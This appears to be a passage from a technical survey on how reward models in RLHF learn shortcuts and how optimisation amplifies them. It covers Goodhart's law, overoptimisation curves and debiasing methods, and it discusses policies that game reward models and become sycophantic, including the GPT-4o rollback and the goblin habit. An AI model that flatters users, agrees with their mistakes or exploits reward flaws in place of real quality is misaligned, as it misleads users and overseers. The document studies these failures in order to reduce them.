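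In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the training pairs directly. They removed every example containing the feature being tested from a version of UltraFeedback, then added a few pairs in which the preferred response had the feature and the other was the same text without it. They trained a reward model on each resulting mixture, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model.

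| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Win rate for bold | Win rate for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The base data had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. So few pairs can have a large effect because the two responses in each differ only in the feature, and the rest of the data contains no examples of the feature that might counteract them. Filtering out a feature therefore doesn't make the reward model indifferent to it, since a few missed examples could determine the model's preference.

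Even with no bold text in the training pairs, the reward model chose the response with bold text in 57.5% of 200 test pairs, which is only about two standard errors above 50%. If the effect is real, the base model is a likely source, since the Llama model already used a lot of bold text and lists in its own answers.

The top two rows of the table also show that generative reward models, which write out their judgements, can be swayed by wording and layout unrelated to an answer's quality. GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic favoured every feature tested, in at least 75% of pairs, and GPT-4 sometimes chose a well-formatted answer over one with better content. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023 and Skywork-Critic from 2024, so the figures may not hold for newer judges.

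### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Tong and colleagues showed that preference models often score a response that agrees with the user above a correct one. Fein and colleagues ran a similar test on their five reward models, using questions from GSM8K and three other sets covering general knowledge and reasoning. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user offered no opinion, because following a wrong suggestion on other questions might reflect reasonable uncertainty. Then they added a suggested answer to the user's message and recorded how often the reward model scored that answer highest.

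| Reward model | Follows a wrong suggestion | Follows a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. DeBERTa follows the user about as often when the suggestion is wrong as when it is right. AllenAI's model almost never rejects a correct suggestion, but it accepts more than half of the wrong ones. How often it accepts them also depends on the subject. It followed wrong suggestions on 75.6% of GSM8K questions and 26.5% of questions from PlausibleQA, a general-knowledge set.

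These tests don't show where the preference for agreement comes from. Labellers may enjoy agreement, but honest labels could produce the same effect. If users who state an opinion in the training prompts are usually right, agreement predicts correctness, and a reward model will learn to use it. The base model seems to matter too, since the Skywork models share a training pipeline but their rates for wrong suggestions range from 23.7% to 43.1%. Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias by removing one direction from a model's internal activations, but trying the same on sycophancy also reduced agreement with users who were right.

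### Hedging and stated confidence

Reward models also tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". They argue that a reward model with knowledge of the subject should rank the answers, from best to worst, as direct and correct, hedged and correct, hedged and wrong, and direct and wrong.

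Hedging the correct answer lowered the five models' accuracy at ranking it above a direct wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The four newer models lost between 22.6 and 30.6 points. DeBERTa lost only 9.4, but its accuracy without hedging was already about 50%, so it had little room to fall. On multiple-choice GSM8K questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

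The models also preferred direct answers when both answers were wrong. On the same questions, each of the four newer models scored the direct version higher at least 94% of the time. AllenAI's model was an exception on PlausibleQA, where it preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time. Fein and colleagues used a single hedging sentence, so other wordings might give different figures.

Two studies tested whether reward models favour claims of high confidence only when they can tell that the answer is right. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) added confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to responses and found reward models biased against expressions of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues used the words "low", "medium" and "high" instead, because some models favoured particular numbers. For each question, they recorded whether the reward model scored the correct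 answer highest, and which confidence label it scored highest when attached to the correct answer. If the preferred label tracked the model's accuracy perfectly, the rank correlation between the two would be 1. It was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 0.07 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and zero for DeBERTa.

Reward models with different base models and training data penalize hedging, so a single unusual data set is unlikely to be the cause. Hedged answers may be wrong more often in typical preference pairs, or labellers may dislike doubt even in correct answers.

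### Answer position

Fein and colleagues found that reward models, like language models that answer multiple-choice questions, favour options in certain positions. They moved the correct option through positions A to D and measured how often each reward model scored the correct response highest. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 0.8 percentage points for Skywork-Llama-8B on the knowledge test MMLU to 27.7 points for DeBERTa on GSM8K.

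They also listed the options in an ordinary sentence. DeBERTa was more accurate when the correct option came last, and the four newer models were more accurate when it came first. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the accuracy gap between first and last place was 24.3 points on GSM8K but only 1.8 on MMLU, so a model with a small bias on one benchmark can have a large one on another.

Developers rarely train reward models on multiple-choice questions, so labels for such questions are an unlikely cause. The base model is a more plausible cause, since language models have the same tendency. On GSM8K, the standard deviation was 17.2 points for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and below 8 for the two larger Skywork models, though this comparison can't separate the effects of model family and size.

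### The style of a particular language model

A reward model might also favour text that reads as if a particular language model had written it. To measure this, Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each response was under ten language models. For language model m, they defined

s_m(y | x) = log P_m(y | x) / (number of bytes in y),

and subtracted the median of the same quantity over the other nine models. A positive difference means that the response is more typical of m than of the others. They then correlated this difference with the reward over 4,800 responses to real users' prompts, which came from 24 language models.

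The average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model, but some individual correlations were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Skywork-Llama-8B gave lower scores to text typical of Llama-2-7B, with a correlation of −0.21. Squaring the correlations gives a rough estimate that style is associated with about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and about 14% in the strongest case.

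This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the tests that edit a response, because it doesn't control for quality. Text that Qwen2.5 finds probable may simply be better than text that Llama 2 finds probable. The pattern also isn't simply a preference for the reward model's own base model. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, for example, is built on Qwen3-0.6B but has a correlation of −0.05 with that model's style and 0.37 with Qwen2.5-7B's. Fein and colleagues suspect that the pattern comes from how the pairs were sampled, since Llama, Qwen and Google's Gemma models wrote many of the responses in public preference data.

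### Preferences inherited from the base model

Questions with no correct answer provide the clearest evidence that a reward model's base model shapes its scores. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, favored variants of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how much their token rankings differed.

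Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the same ten models on 54 versions of such questions. They used a dictionary from psychology that separates words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", from words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". Llama-based reward models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher. The order reversed for questions about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

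The same difference exists before any reward modelling. Llama and Gemma give different probabilities to these words both as chat models and in their original form, before developers trained them to follow instructions. To compare the models over the whole vocabulary, Christian and colleagues used the idea behind DPO's implicit reward: the log ratio of two models' probabilities can serve as a reward that would turn one model into the other. Very rare tokens can produce large ratios that never affect a real answer, so the researchers weighted each ratio by the token's average probability:

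score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. With the smallest Gemma model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models that they compared, and the gap generally grew with model size.

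Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma chat model, using identical preference pairs and settings. On about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest early in training, narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 steps, and then stayed roughly constant. They also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another source. More data reduced the gap, and it took about 100,000 pairs to bring the two models close together. Changing the source of the data made little difference.

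More training data didn't always remove the differences between reward models built on different base models. A reward model built on Qwen favoured relationship words even more than the Gemma one did, and it still differed from the Llama model at the largest amount of data tested. Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved the model's leanings as well.

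These preferences show that a reward model's scores depend on the network it started from where the preference data contains little information about a comparison. They aren't shortcuts in the strict sense, because neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a better answer by any agreed standard. The evidence comes mostly from one-word replies, though the 2025 study found similar patterns in replies of up to nine tokens. Neither study trained a policy on these rewards to see whether its longer answers would differ.

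## How optimisation magnifies a shortcut

Tests on fixed responses show which features a reward model favours, but how much those features affect a policy also depends on how strongly developers optimise the policy for reward. Under a KL penalty, the same difference in score changes the policy's behaviour more when β is lower, as in the earlier example with two possible responses.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula for how much a behaviour spreads. Let g be 1 for responses that show some behaviour and 0 for the rest. Moving from the reference policy to the optimal one changes the behaviour's share of responses by

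Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)],

where the covariance and the average are over the reference policy's responses. When β is high, this is roughly p(1 − p)/β times the gap in average score between responses with and without the behaviour, where p is the behaviour's initial share.

Strong optimisation can reverse the direction of the change, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. Suppose a user makes a mistake. Half of the reference policy's answers correct it, and each of these scores 1. The other half agree with the user, and 5% of those score 3 while the rest score 0, for an average of 0.15. At β = 1, agreement falls from 50% to 42%. At β = 0.25, it rises to 99%, and almost all the agreeing answers are ones that score 3. Based on average scores alone, we would expect agreement to fall in both cases.

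### Best-of-16 with a length bias

Best-of-n sampling shows the same effect without training. Suppose quality Q and length L are independent standard normal variables across a policy's answers to a prompt. The true reward is Q, but the reward model returns Q + L.

The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, so a perfect reward model would raise quality by 1.77 standard deviations. The biased score has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's score averages 1.77 × √2 = 2.50. Quality and length contribute equally to that score, so each rises by about 1.25 standard deviations. Reaching a quality of 1.77 with this reward model takes about 100 samples instead of 16, and also makes the answers 1.77 standard deviations longer.

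A smaller bias does less damage here. If the score is Q + 0.2L, best-of-16 raises quality by 1.73 and length by only 0.35. But best-of-n can only choose among answers the reference policy already gives, whereas training can produce new ones. The simulated Reacher arm, for example, learned to spin so fast that a small weight on joint speed dominated its reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that policies drift towards surface features because these are easier to produce than better reasoning.

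### Three forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it. Three, the regressional, extremal and causal, can arise from a shortcut without any intent to deceive. In the fourth, adversarial mechanism, someone deliberately games the measure.

Regressional Goodhart arises when the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The best-of-16 example has this form, with length acting as noise in a measurement of quality. For independent normal variables, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected quality of an answer with score s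 is

E[Q | score = s] = s · Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(L)) = s/2.

With regressional Goodhart of this kind, the score overstates the gain in quality by a factor of two, but more optimisation still improves quality.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches responses where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose the true reward is Q − 0.4L², so that answers much longer or shorter than usual are worse. Length and true reward are uncorrelated among the reference policy's answers, but selecting strongly for length lowers the true reward. The table shows the average gain over a single sample when the reward model still returns Q + L.

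| Samples | Proxy reward | True reward is Q | True reward is Q − 0.4L² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.37 |

With a cost for unusual length, the true reward peaks and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. This is overoptimisation.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a policy changes a feature that is only correlated with the goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes the relationship between proxy and goal as non-causal, so intervening on one may not affect the other. Gao and colleagues give the example of informative answers, which tend to be both longer and better. Picking the longest of several existing answers may therefore find an informative one, but a policy that learns to pad its answers makes them longer without adding information. The best-of-16 example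 isn't causal Goodhart, because length and quality were never correlated in it.

### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can be optimised against a proxy reward model before the true reward falls. Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT work, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response always marked as preferred. The researchers kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

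The gold score rose and then fell. Two curves described it well as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The fitted constants α and β differ between the curves, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value of zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, so it declines more slowly. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL divergence (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when calculated with natural logarithms). They then confirmed the formula's prediction up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

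Gao and colleagues interpret the constants through Goodhart's law. They attribute a proxy score that rises faster than α to regressional Goodhart, and β mostly to extremal Goodhart, since regressional error alone wouldn't make the gold score fall. This is an interpretation of the fit, because they did not identify which features the policies exploited.

Larger proxy reward models reached higher gold scores. For PPO, a single α fitted all sizes, and β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the data improved the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same data instead of one didn't improve it.

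Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

But KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation methods. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

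The gold-model design also misses some errors. If the gold model itself scores padded answers higher, the experiment counts padding as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the design does not capture mismatches between labels and what people want.

### What later experiments changed

Other teams have reproduced the rise and fall with different models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found the same pattern under PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, both from the OPT family.

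Dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL constraint, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the data set. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and under looser constraints they often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao's PPO formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well as Gao's formula.

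The smallest model overoptimised soonest. Its implicit reward also depended much more on length than the larger models' did. Penalising length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not stop the win rate from declining, which suggests the models also exploited other features.

Gao's team did not find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no policy can gain more than

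σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. In the best-of-16 example, K is 1.84 nats and σ is 1, so the KL part of the bound is 1.92, slightly above the 1.77 that a perfect reward model achieves. When K exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons become the limit, and a larger KL budget adds nothing to the bound. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that the budget grow with log(pM).

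They tested the data part of the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the best gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square root. They took the comparisons from a gold model and trained no policy, so the rule remains untested for human labels and reinforcement learning.

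### What the KL penalty can and can't prevent

In Gao's PPO experiments, a KL penalty acted like stopping training early. It kept the policy from moving as far, but at any given KL divergence it raised the proxy score without improving the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found the penalty more useful. Combining several reward models reduced overoptimisation under PPO, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

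The KL penalty does little to prevent shortcuts based on common features. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers contain a list. A policy that always uses a list, but otherwise keeps the relative probabilities of answers the same, has a KL divergence of log(1/0.5) = 0.69 nats from the reference policy. If only 1% of the reference policy's answers contained a list, the divergence would be 4.6 nats. The penalty depends on how unusual the new answers are under the reference policy, so it is smaller for a common bad habit than for a rare improvement.

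Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. Write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The result has three premises:

1. The proxy reward is heavy-tailed on the reference policy's responses, because of the error. This means that the probability of a score above x eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t.
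2. The true reward is light-tailed, so its extreme values are much rarer.
3. The reward depends only on the finished text, which the policy builds by adding one token after another.

Under these assumptions, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, but a true reward no better than the reference policy's. Such a policy copies the reference policy almost all the time and very rarely gives a response whose proxy reward has a huge error.

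For example, let the probability of an error above x be 1/x³. Suppose a policy gives responses with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases, whereas the reference policy does so once in a billion. The average error rises by at least 10, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats between the policies. If the policy instead gives errors above 100,000 in 0.01% of cases, the average still rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.002 nats. With a light tail of exp(−x), the KL divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases. The third premise ensures that a language model can produce the required mixture of texts. Because the true reward is light-tailed, its average can't improve much when the KL divergence is tiny.

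The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that in practice the reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together. They also prove that if error and true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

The assumption that a reward model's errors are independent of answer quality is doubtful. Kwa and colleagues construct an example in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but occur only for middling answers. Selecting very high scores then mostly returns middling answers. A shortcut such as rewarding padding can have the same effect, because padding raises the error and may also lower quality.

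Tests of two open reward models found no clear heavy tail. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to normal. A search found high-scoring token sequences, but they were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These tests measured the proxy reward, not its error, and couldn't cover all possible texts. If Gao's reward models were light-tailed too, the theorem doesn't explain their overoptimisation, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors were correlated with low quality instead.

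*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about error tails without considering a KL penalty. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect, but if errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring cases.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

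The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

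The tests before release had generally looked good. OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small trial with real users also gave positive results. Such trials include thumbs-up ratings in their measures, so a preference for agreement could raise both the reward and the test result. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user data and released the update.

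OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that the changes "may have played a part". It did not report retraining the model without the new signal, and it did not publish the signals' weights or the sycophancy rates before and after the update. Its account therefore doesn't establish how much the thumbs ratings contributed, or whether a reward model had learned a shortcut or had accurately predicted what users would rate highly.

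### Following a named bias through training

Shapira and colleagues tested more directly whether a reward model's preference for agreement predicts a change in behaviour. They used factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average.

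They then applied best-of-n to a policy that had not been through RLHF. As n grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and decreased on the others. A version of the policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the original across the full set of prompts. The best-of-n result is stronger evidence for the predicted mechanism because only the number of samples changed, whereas PPO training changed much else about the policy.

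According to the theory, with unlimited data and preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model gives agreement a higher average reward if the average log-odds of agreement winning in the labels are positive. Agreement can win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. For example, if it wins 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs and 1% of the time in the rest, it wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09.

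OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing tendency to mention goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, one of the styles that ChatGPT users could choose. After GPT-5.1 launched, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The Nerdy style later accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without those words.

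Mentions of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only when those instructions were present. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread beyond the rewarded setting, and suggests that training on the model's own outputs reinforced it. The evidence comes from audits and training records rather than a controlled experiment that varied only the reward. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

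## Methods for training shortcuts out

OpenAI could delete the reward that had encouraged goblins, but a developer whose general-purpose reward model favours length or bold text usually wants to keep the model and remove only the shortcut. Researchers have tried to do this by changing the preference pairs, changing the loss or the network, correcting the scores of a finished model, and combining several models. Some of these methods work only if someone identifies the shortcut in advance.

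### Changing the training pairs

Singhal and colleagues tried balancing preference pairs by length, with mixed results, perhaps because features correlated with length stayed unbalanced. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried to balance many features at once without listing them. A response has the same length and formatting whatever prompt it is paired with, but its relevance depends on the prompt. This difference doesn't show in ordinary preference data because both responses in a pair answer the prompt, so a reward model can often pick the winner without using the prompt.

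RRM (robust reward model) adds training pairs that mix responses from different prompts. It combines each prompt's preferred and rejected responses with both responses from each of two other randomly chosen prompts. These six responses form 15 pairs, including the original. In eight of the new pairs, only one response was written for the prompt, and it counts as the winner even if labellers rejected it in the original comparison. In the other six, neither response was written for the prompt, and the pair counts as a tie with a target probability of 0.5.

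In the earlier worked example, where the longer answer wins 90% of pairs, a score based on length alone puts the longer answer 2.20 points ahead. With six ties added for each original pair, the longer answer wins the equivalent of 0.9 + 3 = 3.9 comparisons out of seven. If relevance settles the other eight added pairs, the best-fitting lead falls to ln(3.9/3.1) = 0.23 points. Liu and colleagues argue that their added pairs completely remove the influence of features such as length, but a small bonus remains in this example because the original pairs are still in the data.

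The experiment started with 700,000 preference pairs and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. The researchers first trained an ordinary reward model and ran it on a random half of the new pairs. They kept only those where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the target, bringing the total to 2.4 million pairs. This filter tends to keep cases such as a short, relevant answer that the ordinary model scores below a long, irrelevant one. Preferred responses were longer in about 60% of the original pairs, but in the enlarged set they were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones.

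| RewardBench category | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Chat Hard | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% |

The gains on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, come from difficult chat comparisons and safety, while accuracy on reasoning falls by four points. Liu and colleagues suggest that such features affect mathematics and code less, which would explain why reasoning accuracy did not improve but not why it fell.

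They also used each reward model to choose the best and worst of five responses per prompt and trained policies on these pairs with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with GPT-4's, the length-corrected win rate rose from 33.46% with the ordinary reward model to 52.49% with RRM. The average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. With best-of-64 sampling instead of DPO, the corrected win rate rose from 40.52% to 62.82%. Leaving out the ties lowered the DPO win rate only to 51.73%, so the mismatched pairs and the filter probably account for most of the gain.

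RRM needs no list of shortcuts, but it assumes that features independent of the prompt don't affect quality. A reader can judge spelling and clarity without seeing the prompt, so RRM treats them the same way as length. It also misses shortcuts that depend on the prompt. A reward model could get every added pair right and still favour answers that agree with the user. The method takes considerable compute, since the developer trains two reward models, the second on more than three times as many pairs.

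Other methods generate new responses instead of reusing existing ones. Crome, from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026), has a language model edit an answer to improve or worsen a stated quality, such as accuracy. The original and edited answers form a pair in which the better answer is known. Crome also adds pairs that differ mainly in irrelevant ways and labels them as ties. The language model must be able to identify the qualities that matter for a prompt, and its edits must not introduce new patterns that the reward model could learn as shortcuts. For example, if every worsened answer were also shorter, the pairs would teach the reward model to prefer longer answers.

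### Changing the loss or the network

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) targets length alone. Its reward model has two outputs, one for quality and one for length:

r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + r_L(x, y).

The Bradley-Terry loss applies to the sum of two rewards, r_L and r_Q. Additional loss terms push r_L to correlate with response length and r_Q not to. The policy then trains on r_Q alone.

A score that doesn't correlate with length can still penalise it. In the worked example, correct answers tend to be longer, so apparent correctness has a correlation of 0.32 with being the longer answer. A quality output that gave 0.85 points for apparent correctness and ignored length would then correlate with length. To bring that correlation to zero, it must subtract 0.85 × 0.32 = 0.27 points from the longer answer. The length output can add these points back, so the fit to the labels doesn't get worse.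 But the policy is trained without the length output, so the shorter of two equally correct answers scores higher.

Liu and colleagues included ODIN in their DPO comparison. The policy trained using ODIN wrote the shortest answers, averaging 1,559 characters. Its length-corrected win rate was 48.29%, compared with 33.46% for the policy trained using the ordinary reward model. Without the correction, its win rate was lower than that policy's, at 37.13% compared with 41.07%. The judge may be biased toward long answers, or some of the ODIN policy's answers may have been too short, and these averages can't distinguish between the two explanations.

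Ye and colleagues extend the idea to several features with PRISM, whose loss for a pair is

−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) − λ₁K) + λ₂ · Σⱼ corr(r, φⱼ)².

Here φⱼ is a feature that the reward model should ignore, and K measures how similar the two responses are in these features:

K = Σⱼ αⱼ · exp(−(φⱼ(winner) − φⱼ(loser))² / ωⱼ²),

where the weights αⱼ add up to 1 and each ωⱼ sets how quickly similarity falls off. K is 1 when the features match and close to 0 when they are far apart. Subtracting λ₁K increases the loss most for pairs that are alike in length, tone and so on, and thus gives more influence to comparisons that those features can't explain. The effect is small, because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1 in the experiments and so raises the gradient from a pair by at most 10.5%. The last term penalises any correlation between the reward and each feature across a training batch.

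To penalise correlations between reward and particular features, developers have to choose the features beforehand. Ye and colleagues computed length and vocabulary diversity with simple rules and had GPT-4o rate other attributes, including sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness, from 0 to 10. Helpfulness is much of what a reward model should measure, so penalising its correlation with reward can remove part of the intended signal. The ratings also cost money, since GPT-4o has to read every response.

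PRISM, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for the best competing method on a model of the same size. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of correct and incorrect answers, its reported average of 71.0% was the highest of 13 reward models. (Its scores for the four subjects average 73.1%, so at least one of the published figures is wrong.) On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, PRISM scored 46.9%, and several of the other reward models did better, with a top score of 53.0%. Those comparisons test most directly for a style shortcut, so the evidence that PRISM removes it is weaker than the overall ranking suggests. PRISM's rewards had close to zero correlation with length, tone and sycophancy, but its training loss penalises such correlations directly.

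A factored reward model tries to avoid naming features. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe one called CausalRM. An ordinary reward model computes its score from a long list of internal numbers that represent the prompt and response. CausalRM compresses this list into two shorter ones, a causal list of 128 numbers and a non-causal list of 512, and its training has four parts:

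1. The reward output sees only the causal list and learns from the usual preference loss.
2. A second output, the adversary, tries to predict the preferred response from the non-causal list. Training improves the adversary but changes the rest of the network in the opposite direction, so that the non-causal list becomes useless for this prediction.
3. A decoder reconstructs the original numbers from both lists, which discourages the network from discarding information.
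4. A KL cost on each list limits how much information it can carry.

None of these parts can separate a spurious feature from a relevant one if both predict the labels. In the worked example, length predicts the winner in 90% of pairs, so the preference loss favours keeping length in the causal list, and the adversary pushes it out of the non-causal list. Yang and colleagues prove that a method of this kind can recover the causal factors, but their proof assumes data from varied settings in which the spurious features change while the effect of the causal factors stays the same. They acknowledge that recovering causes from observed preferences alone is still an open problem.

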